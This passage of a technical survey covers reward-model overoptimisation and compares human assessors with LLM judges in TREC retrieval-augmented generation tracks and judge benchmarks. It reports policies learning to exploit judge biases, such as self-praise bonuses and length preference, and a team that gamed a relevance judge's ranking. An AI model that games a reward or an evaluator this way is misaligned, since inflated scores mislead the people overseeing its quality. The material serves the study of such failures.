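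Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with LLM judges. In each of eight training runs, they added a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy exploited the bonus in six runs, starting after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to start earlier when the feature was initially correlated with good answers. It never exploited the bonus in the other two runs, perhaps because the feature was too rare.

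Even a consistent error may do no harm if the policy does not learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on programming tests that let some wrong programs pass with training on stricter tests. The lax tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the paper reports no loss of accuracy on new problems.

Some rating errors may help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that the policy can become more likely to write mediocre answers with middling rewards, which can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Underrating these answers can therefore speed up progress towards better ones. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have a negligible effect.

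### Human raters and the models fitted to them

This argument also applies to human raters. If people overrate a confident tone, a policy trained on their ratings will adopt it. When people grade every answer, the number of ratings limits this effect, but a reward model fitted to their choices can apply their bias to millions of new answers.

Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters choose the longer one 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. More comparisons make that estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to zero. They do, however, reduce the effect of random rating errors on the fit.

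The reward model also makes its own errors, especially on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, it may reward answers for being far longer than is useful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguish this mismatch between the reward model and the labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raters can, for instance, choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs, and fixing the reward model would not correct that.

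### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score generally kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell, an effect called overoptimisation.

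They tracked the policy's progress with KL divergence, a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved from their starting point. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the change in the gold score fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand formula applies to writing $n$ answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and the right-hand formula applies to reinforcement learning. $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. In the left-hand formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

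Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.

Random noise alone would not explain the peak. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

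$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

With equal variances, that is half a point. The real gain is smaller than the rise in score, but it never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, though they did not test this directly.

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

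Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and test it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Increasing $M$ from 10,000 to 100 million doubles $\log M$, which raises the best achievable gain by only 41%. Raising $K$ above about $\log M$ adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

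### Larger judges and more accurate judges

A generative reward model is an LLM trained to judge outputs and write its verdict as text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges to train policies to write stories. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. It labelled pairs of stories to train smaller judges, each of which then chose between pairs of new stories from the policy. Results are in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

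Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning produced these gold ratings, averaged over each run's five best points:

| Judge size | Gold rating of the policy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 |
| 8 billion | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 1630 |

Among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion model did slightly better than the 14-billion one, at 1488 to 1437.

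At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on existing stories more often than the non-reasoning judges did. But in seven of eight direct comparisons, policies trained with the non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak rating. The average advantage was 126 points, although the uncertainty range excluded zero in only five cases. Between steps 320 and 460, one reasoning judge's ratings of its policy rose steadily from 1808 to 1972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

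Accuracy on existing answers still had some value, since judges trained on the gold labels produced higher peaks than untrained ones. It was less useful for choosing between good judges. One judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than a later version did at 82.3%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similarly rough relationship in another study, where judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it.

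Raychev and colleagues point out that mistakes on different pairs of answers change the policy by different amounts and in different directions, and that the pairs change as the policy does. Accuracy doesn't measure these effects or how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training extremely slow if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. The same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

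The reversal between the two kinds of judge is less certain than it appears from the numbers. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold evaluator gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured the non-reasoning judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it chose those from the non-reasoning judges 42 times, close to an even split.

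### Where the assumptions fail

Rad and colleagues' result holds only if the chance of a rating error depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is right. Real errors rarely meet that condition. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. Adding judges may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, the votes of nine leading models were about as informative as two independent votes.

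*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects for noise by adjusting rewards with one pair of error rates, estimated on a small set of labelled answers. This suits errors with stable rates. A related correction failed when the wrong rewards were correlated with the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Random noise can also do more damage than the theory predicts. One model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards, although $J$, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was still 0.4.

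The formula for a score also treats "true quality" as one number. The experts and crowdworkers who rated the same news summaries gave almost unrelated scores, so each group's idea of quality would have counted as bias by the other's standard. The faults that are visible also depend on the choice of standard. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt cannot penalise that repetition.

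Training can also magnify an honest disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and the policy starts out writing each half the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher than the long one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual training objective as the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies the initial odds of the short answer by $e^{0.41/\tau}$. With $\tau$ = 1, it writes the short answer 60% of the time, matching the raters' split, but with $\tau$ = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time.

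## Studies comparing human assessors and LLM judges on cited answers

The largest comparisons of human and machine ratings of cited answers come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation campaign run by the US standards agency NIST. The organisers publish questions and a document collection, research teams submit their systems' answers, and NIST's assessors judge them. LLMs rate the same answers, so the results show how often their ratings differ from the assessors' and in which direction, but no system is trained on the ratings.

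TREC's 2024 RAG track took its questions from Bing's search logs. One question was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words, using a collection of 113 million web passages and citing passages sentence by sentence.

### Labelling from scratch and editing a model's labels

Thakur and colleagues gathered 10,907 human labels of citation support (full, partial or none) across 45 submissions and 36 questions. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the assessors checked only the first because of budget limits. They labeled from scratch for 22 questions, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label next to each sentence and cited passage and could keep or change it.

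| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22 | 14 |
| Human labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Agreement where GPT-4o chose "full" | 66% | 76% |
| Agreement where GPT-4o chose "partial" | 33% | 59% |
| Agreement where GPT-4o chose "none" | 76% | 84% |
| Pairs where GPT-4o chose "full" and the person "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

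(The kappas and the three rows below them follow from the published totals.)

The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% may partly reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. Agreement rose most on pairs that GPT-4o had labeled "partial", while the share of pairs that GPT-4o labeled "full" and the assessor labeled "none" hardly changed. Anchoring would produce this pattern because an assessor who finds "partial" defensible on a borderline pair has little reason to change it, even if they would have chosen "none" without seeing GPT-4o's label.

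But the two conditions covered different questions, and the 14 may have been easier to judge. GPT-4o used "partial" less often on the 14 questions (32% of pairs, against 36%), but this explains little of the gap. If assessors had agreed with each type of label as often as they did when judging from scratch, the difference would have raised agreement only to 57%. Seeing the label may also have made some assessors more accurate, by leading them to a supporting phrase they had missed. To separate these effects, assessors would have to label the same pairs with and without suggested labels, some of them deliberately wrong. Without such a test, 56% is the safer estimate of how often GPT-4o matches a person working alone.

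GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors. When assessors labeled from scratch, GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of disagreements. Kendall's tau between the GPT-4o and assessor rankings of systems was still above 0.79 in both conditions.

The ranking used two support scores, one averaged over an answer's citations and the other over all its sentences. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partly supporting citation and one with no citation. It would score 0.75 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The organisers' own GPT-4o baseline scored 0.65 on the first and 0.40 on the second, because it left many sentences uncited. A policy rewarded only on the first measure could raise its score by deleting its weaker citations.

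### Re-checking the disagreements

When a person and a model disagree, the person isn't always right. Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 of the pairs that the assessor and GPT-4o had labeled differently, about 15 per question, and had another person label them from scratch. On pairs from the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time, and chose the third label for the rest. On pairs from the editing condition, they agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time.

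Some of the assessors' mistakes came from careless reading. One answer stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "none". Assessors also sometimes chose "full" for a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o instead confused related terms (such as police and security specialists), overlooked unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and chose "partial" when the passage shared only the sentence's general theme.

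The re-check is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than it looks. It relied on one person, who chose "full" for half of the pairs, whereas the assessors had chosen "none" for 47% of them. Since GPT-4o had usually given the higher label, anyone with a lenient standard for support would have agreed with it more often, however carefully they read.

The kappas from this sample are also easy to misread, because the sample includes only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, which presumably leaves out most of the easy ones. In the from-scratch condition, the new person's labels had a kappa of 0.29 with GPT-4o's and −0.03 with the assessors'. The −0.03 doesn't mean that two people would agree no better than chance on the full set of pairs.

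A rough estimate for all pairs puts the easy ones back. Suppose the new person would have accepted the shared label on 90% of the pairs where the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. Their overall agreement would then be

$$0.56 \times 0.9 + 0.44 \times 0.51 = 73\%$$

with GPT-4o, and 64% with the assessors. The 90% is a guess, but the gap of about nine points doesn't depend on it, because the agreed pairs add the same amount to both figures.

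Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt. On the from-scratch pairs, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. A kappa of 0.60 here means the two models gave the same label on roughly three-quarters of the pairs. The new person gave GPT-4o's label on only half, so on about a quarter of the pairs the two models agreed with each other but not with the new person. Some of those disagreements will be human mistakes. The rest are errors that the two models share, and a developer who trained a policy against GPT-4o and checked the results with Llama would probably miss them.

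### Counting the facts in an answer

An answer can have perfect citations and still leave out the main point. To measure completeness, TREC assessors have used "nuggets" since 2003. A nugget is a single fact that a good answer to the question should contain. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o take over the work:

1. Collect the passages that an assessor or a model has judged to be at least related to the question.
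2. GPT-4o reads them and keeps updating a list of up to 30 facts, each no more than 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact "vital" (a good answer must include it) or "okay" (useful but not essential). The 20 most important facts stay on the list.
4. GPT-4o compares an answer with the list and marks each nugget as fully present, partly present or absent.
5. The main score is the number of vital nuggets fully present, divided by the number of vital nuggets.

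One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Take five of its nuggets:

| Nugget | Importance | GPT-4o's mark for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Present |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | Absent |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly present |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Present |
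| The trade led to more slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly present |

Two of the four vital nuggets are fully present, so the answer scores 0.5 on these five nuggets. The partly present one gets no credit. Citations don't affect the score, so a fact counts even without a source.

NIST's assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets for 36 questions, wrote nuggets from scratch for another 20, and marked all the answers by hand without seeing any model output. Across systems, tau between the fully automatic scores and the human scores was 0.89 for the edited lists and 0.73 for the lists written from scratch. Some of that drop comes from having fewer questions, since tau was 0.83 on 20 of the questions with edited lists. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain some of the rest, because assessors who start from GPT-4o's draft may end up with nuggets similar to GPT-4o's.

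Agreement on individual questions was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately on each question with an edited list, tau averaged 0.49, which they consider too weak for diagnosing individual answers. Assuming no ties, a tau of 0.49 means that the automatic and human scores put about three in four pairs of answers in the same order. Training also compares answers to the same question, so the 0.49 is more informative for a reward than the 0.89.

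When GPT-4o marked the answers against nuggets that people had edited, instead of nuggets it had written alone, average tau within a question rose from 0.49 to 0.66. That suggests that a good part of the disagreement is about which facts matter, not whether an answer contains them. Having people work on the nuggets is also convenient, because one list can be used for every answer to its question. Editing a list took about an hour and writing one took about two and a half, so lists for 5,000 training questions would take 5,000 to 12,500 hours, however many answers the policy wrote.

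GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors in marking nuggets, although it had been more lenient in judging citations. Both results arose because it used the middle label more often than the assessors did. With the edited lists, it marked 19% of nuggets as partly present, while the assessors marked 7%. In the citation study, it often chose "partial" where a human chose "none", which raised the average. In the nugget study, it often chose the middle label where a human chose "present", which lowered the strict score because that score gives no credit for partly present nuggets. Developers therefore can't describe a judge as lenient or harsh without naming the task and the scoring rule.

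### Cited answers at TREC in 2025

The 2025 RAG track replaced short queries with requests several sentences long. Its organisers, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), again report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that human and automatic scores rank systems similarly but agree poorly on single questions. The direction of the errors changed, however, as GPT-4.1 gave all 20 hand-marked systems higher nugget scores than NIST's assessors did on the 22 requests with human marks. Using the same nuggets, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 0.34 and the assessors' averaged 0.25.

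The automatic judge for citations was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It gave higher support scores than the human assessors did to every system that both rated, but the difference varied from 0.02 to 0.31, which changed the ranking. The assessors gave one system 0.75 and another 0.49, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.79 and 0.80. Something about the second system's answers raised the judge's score but not the assessors', and a policy can learn to exploit this kind of error.

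The track's results also show how differently systems can do on completeness and support:

| System | Vital nuggets, people | Vital nuggets, GPT-4.1 | Citation support, people | Citation support, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| wingii-3-rl-refined | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

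Among the 20 systems that people marked by hand, the one with the best-supported sentences had the lowest nugget score. The human assessors and LLM judges agree on this, so a reward for support alone would favour that system whichever of them gave the ratings.

Agreement was lower in RAGTIME, another 2025 track, in which systems wrote English reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compared human scores with those of Auto-ARGUE, an automatic version of the same procedure that used Llama 3 70B and nuggets written by people. Across systems, tau was 0.66 for sentence support, 0.55 for nugget coverage and 0.62 for the two combined. The combined figure fell to 0.50 on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and less to swaps between closely scored systems. Auto-ARGUE's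 scores were again higher than the human ones. For the system with the best combined human score, Auto-ARGUE's nugget coverage score was 0.50, compared with a human-based score of 0.23.

The "human" scores in RAGTIME are based partly on a model's labels. An error in assigning the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 citation labels missing, and the organisers filled them in with GPT-5 Mini. On 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. Counting all the unlabelled citations as unsupported would have given nearly the same support ranking (a tau of 0.91 with the published one), but counting them all as supported would have given a tau of only 0.48.

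The RAGTIME data were later used in a contest between automatic judges. *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues) describes the entries from a university course, one of which won. The winning judge was a small model that only checks whether the first document cited for a sentence entails it. Its ranking of systems correlated with the human ranking at a tau of 0.56. Auto-ARGUE, which the organisers ran for comparison, reached 0.64, and ranking systems by answer length reached 0.22. A judge that had GPT-4o mini check a five-item list of important content reached 0.30.

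The small model did well because the official human ranking put a lot of weight on citations. On development data, its tau was 0.53 with citation support but 0.25 with nugget coverage, while the checklist judge's was −0.05 with citation support and 0.67 with nugget coverage. Most of the reference scores in that data came from Auto-ARGUE, not from people. A judge's agreement with human ratings of cited answers therefore depends heavily on what people were rating.

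### Crowdworkers and GPT-4o on pairs of answers

TREC's assessors are trained, and their tasks have fairly definite answers. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers for less clear-cut judgments. They collected six answers to each of 65 questions from the 2024 track, three by people and three by GPT-4o. Five workers compared each pair of answers on seven qualities: how well the answer addresses the question, logical flow, consistency of style, breadth, depth, how clearly it relates different views, and overall quality. Some pairs appeared in both orders, giving 1,352 comparisons and 47,320 human judgments. GPT-4o judged the 377 pairs that people had seen in both orders, once with all the qualities in one prompt and once with a separate prompt for each, giving 10,556 judgments.

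The workers often disagreed at first, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Gienapp and colleagues estimated each worker's competence statistically and dropped roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. They then set aside the fifth of pairs on which the workers reached no majority for most qualities, which raised it to 0.48. Both steps raise alpha partly by construction, since they remove workers who disagree with the others and pairs that workers disagree about. But the pairs set aside do seem to be hard to judge, because three of the researchers who judged 30 of them agreed only slightly better than chance on most qualities, with alphas no higher than 0.10. Workers agreed less when they rated answers one at a time than when they compared them, with an alpha of 0.21 even after the competence correction.

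GPT-4o's agreement with the crowd's combined verdicts was close to zero. Alpha ranged from 0.00 for depth to 0.16 for logical flow, however the researchers prompted it. On the 2024 citation labels, alpha between GPT-4o and the assessors was about 0.50 when larger disagreements counted more.

GPT-4o's verdicts were fairly stable when the two answers swapped places, except on depth and, to a lesser extent, breadth, so randomness is not the main explanation. A likelier explanation is that its verdicts on all seven qualities reflected one general preference, since its verdicts on any one quality had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.86 with its verdicts on the others. The crowd separated the qualities better, with pairwise correlations of 0.18 to 0.57, although these were measured with a different coefficient that tends to give lower values.

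This result is compatible with TREC's, because GPT-4o had no source passage or list of facts to check against, and the study compared individual verdicts, without the averaging that makes system rankings agree. The study also left out factual accuracy and faithfulness to sources, because checking them would have required workers to read the sources closely. It therefore provides evidence only about how one 2024 model, with no examples in its prompt, judges style and coverage by impression. Developers use such judges anyway because they cost less. The human judgments cost $3,673, or about 8 cents each, and GPT-4o's cost $45, or less than half a cent each.

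### Can a model's labels replace human ones?

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind TREC, disagree about whether LLM judges can replace human assessors. Most of the dispute concerns labelling how relevant a retrieved passage is to a query, which is a simpler task than grading answers. After the 2024 track, its organisers concluded that labels from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance, could replace fully manual ones for comparing retrieval systems. When they ranked 75 systems with each set of labels, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89.

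Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that a high overall tau comes partly from weak systems that any method can rank correctly. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two methods ordered about 24% of pairs differently. Precision matters most among these systems because new research usually has to show an improvement over them. This evidence is limited because assessors had judged only 27 queries. Two human panels would also agree less on 20 similar systems than on 75 varied ones, and Clarke and Dietz give no figure for agreement between humans.

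Their other objection, which applies directly to training, is that a tool that grades passages can also rank them, so anyone can build the evaluator into the system it evaluates. A team from Clarke's university did roughly this on purpose. It pooled the best passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted the resulting ranking. The submission came fifth when UMBRELA graded the submissions and 28th when human assessors did.

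Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did it, by reordering every system's results with UMBRELA's own labels:

| Systems compared | Tau before reordering | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The reordering consistently improved the systems according to the human labels, but it also made UMBRELA a less accurate measure of them. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. Optimising against a judge can thus improve a system while making the judge's scores unreliable for evaluating it. Reordering is a single optimisation step, much milder than thousands of training updates, and it cannot produce new text designed to score well with the judge.

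Clarke and Dietz also argue that only people can set the standard for relevance, because relevance means usefulness to a person. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a test in which models marked the useful parts of relevant documents and often chose different parts than people did. A model can therefore give a document the right label for the wrong reason. In the 2025 RAG track, the best automatic relevance labels, on a five-point scale, matched the assessors' labels for only 34% of passages (kappa = 0.21).

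The case for replacing human assessors with LLM judges rests on system rankings and on the weaknesses of human labels. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) summarises studies in which model labels largely preserved comparisons between systems and were often more consistent than human ones. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with detailed instructions matched or exceeded human annotators' accuracy. Accuracy is a stronger argument than consistency, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. The re-check of the citation labels found real errors by trained assessors, so human labels cannot be assumed correct. But a careful third reader can only check whether a passage supports a sentence, not whether it would have helped the person who typed the query.

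*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that model judges should reduce human effort but not replace it. It also notes that evaluation is most faithful when it uses real users. By that standard, NIST's assessors are also stand-ins for real users, since they judge answers to questions that someone else asked.

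## Benchmarks of judges and reward models on answers with sources

A benchmark for judges uses pairs of answers selected in advance, whereas the TREC comparisons used whatever answers the research teams submitted. Each benchmark item has a question, the retrieved passages and two answers, one already labelled as better. A judge's score is the share of items on which it picks the better answer.

In one item, the question is who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the passages are about the 2015 draft. Both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. The worse answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers have the first pick in 2018, which the passages don't support.

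Scores from different kinds of judge aren't directly comparable, because the order of two answers can affect which one a language model picks. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter judge changed its choice on 22% of items when the answers appeared in a different order. A reward model of the same size, which scores each answer separately, did so on 0.2%. Some benchmarks therefore report consistent accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores zero. Random guessing scores 25% for an LLM judge but still 50% for a reward model, so a score of 55% is well above chance for an LLM judge and barely above it for a reward model.

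### Where the labels come from

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,485 pairs of answers from 24 language models to questions from 18 datasets. Four commercial models rated the answers. The researchers dropped questions on which those ratings were inconsistent, averaged the remaining ratings, and paired answers whose averages were one to two points apart. A graduate-level annotator labelled 300 of the pairs. These labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.84 overall, but at only 0.78 on citations and 0.74 on questions that require combining several documents.

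Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scored highest of the 45 reward models and LLM judges tested, with 78.3% overall and 68.1% on the citation pairs. GPT-4o scored 69.2% overall. This benchmark averages accuracy over both orders of each pair, so chance is 50%.

GPT-4o was also one of the four models whose ratings produced the labels. The other three, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored between 59.5% and 64.4%, so the choices of all four often differed from labels they had helped produce. The models produced those labels by scoring answers against detailed guidelines, but in the benchmark they compared two answers. Some of the apparent difficulty may come from that change of task.

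A judge can also do fairly well on this benchmark without seeing the sources. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) removed the documents, and four general-purpose reward models lost only three to five points. The best still scored 70.0%. They conclude that the benchmark may mostly test general preferences. They had a stake in the question, since their own reward models, trained to use sources, scored only 59% to 63% with the documents and did better without them. Those models may have transferred badly to new data, but that wouldn't explain why the general-purpose models lost so little without the documents.

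The benchmark does predict how well a reward model chooses among several answers. Jin, Yuan and colleagues had seven reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to a question. The improvement from this selection had an average correlation of 0.80 with the models' accuracy on the pairs that require combining documents.

### An order of criteria

If one answer is more complete and the other is better supported, the label depends on which quality matters more. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, settle this with a fixed order of criteria in ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs:

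1. If the passages don't contain the answer, a refusal is better than an attempt. If they do, the attempt is better.
2. Between two attempts, the one that stays faithful to the passages is better.
3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one is better.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one is better.

Some labels come from people's ratings in older datasets. For other pairs, a language model wrote one of the answers with a deliberate fault. To make an answer less complete, for example, it cut the material attached to some citations and expanded the rest, which kept the length similar. To make an answer less concise, it inserted quotations from the passages. If the model followed its instructions, the correct label is known without a rater, but artificial faults may be easier or harder to spot than those in real answers.

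In early 2025 the best of 20 models was OpenAI's o1, with a consistent accuracy of 55.3%. GPT-4o scored 45.8%. On question answering, o1 scored 96.0% at recognising that an answerable question should get an answer and 84.4% at picking the more faithful answer. It scored 48.4% when the right choice was a refusal and 15.3% when the right choice was the more concise answer. The 15.3% is below the 25% expected from guessing. A preference for length would help explain it, since the better answers in that group averaged 116 tokens and the worse ones 281.

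Judges sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether six judges' explanations for their correct choices relied on the right criterion. When only choices with the right criterion counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Judges mostly had the right reasons on refusal and faithfulness, but not on completeness and conciseness.

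The usual ways of improving judges' accuracy helped little. Telling judges which single criterion to apply raised their scores slightly. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten verdicts from one judge made little difference. Judges also tended to be less accurate on longer passages and answers, and answer length had the larger effect, which is a problem for grading research reports.

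### Training a reward model to use the sources

Most reward models are trained on general chat preferences, where a helpful-sounding answer usually beats a refusal. One such model, with 8 billion parameters, scored the refusal higher in only 8.0% of the pairs where the passages lacked the answer, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Because it consistently scored made-up answers higher, a policy trained to maximize its scores could learn to produce them.

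Coman and colleagues' method, RAGferee, makes more suitable training pairs out of an existing question-answering dataset:

1. Take search queries from the MS MARCO dataset, in which each query comes with ten passages and labels showing which ones contributed to the answer. Match the passages to full documents in TREC's 2024 collection.
2. If a contributing passage has no match, mark the query as unanswerable. The remaining documents are often on the right topic, which makes the missing answer harder to notice.
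3. Have several open-weight models answer a varied sample of 50,000 queries.
4. Have another model, DeepSeek-V3, label whether each answer addresses the query, whether the documents support it, and whether it declines to answer.
5. For an answerable query, pair an answer that is relevant and supported with one that fails on either count. For an unanswerable query, pair an answer that declines with one that doesn't.

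Style plays no part in choosing the winner. The method also balances how often each model's answers win and lose, so a reward model can't score well by recognising one model's style.

A 24-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 4,000 of these pairs scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The best general reward model tested, with 27 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs, scored 59.7%. Another general model, trained on 2.4 million pairs, scored 57.0%.

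| Type of pair | General, 27B | RAGferee, 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Unanswerable question | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5 | 76.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6 | 57.0 |
| Overall | 59.7 | 75.2 |

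Nearly half of the overall gain comes from unanswerable questions, and another quarter from conciseness in question answering. Completeness hardly changed. When Coman and colleagues trained the same model without the documents, it scored only 56.9%, so the gain depends on comparing answers with their sources.

The 75.2% isn't directly comparable with o1's 55.3%, because guessing scores 50% for a reward model and 25% for o1. Coman and colleagues also trained the same 24-billion-parameter model to act as an LLM judge, using the same pairs, and it scored 50.4%. They did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments or use the reward models to train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark, concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

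RAGferee's result, from September 2025, appears to be the highest published score on ContextualJudgeBench, but o1's score is a poor predictor of how newer judges would score on it. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that by October 2025, GPT-5 had a consistent accuracy of 84.9% on JudgeBench, which tests judgments of reasoning without retrieved sources.

### Checking one citation at a time

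A judge that grades citations for training usually sees one claim and one source, not two whole answers. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on this task. They generated reports on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook, which is relevant but doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

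The report had 624 pairs of claim and citation, each judged for relevance and for support, for a total of 1,248 decisions. Six language models proposed labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that deserved to pass with the share of deserving citations that the judge accepted:

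$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts good citations accepted, $FP$ bad ones accepted (false positives) and $FN$ good ones rejected (false negatives). Two judges with nearly the same F1 on support made very different errors (the counts follow from the published rates):

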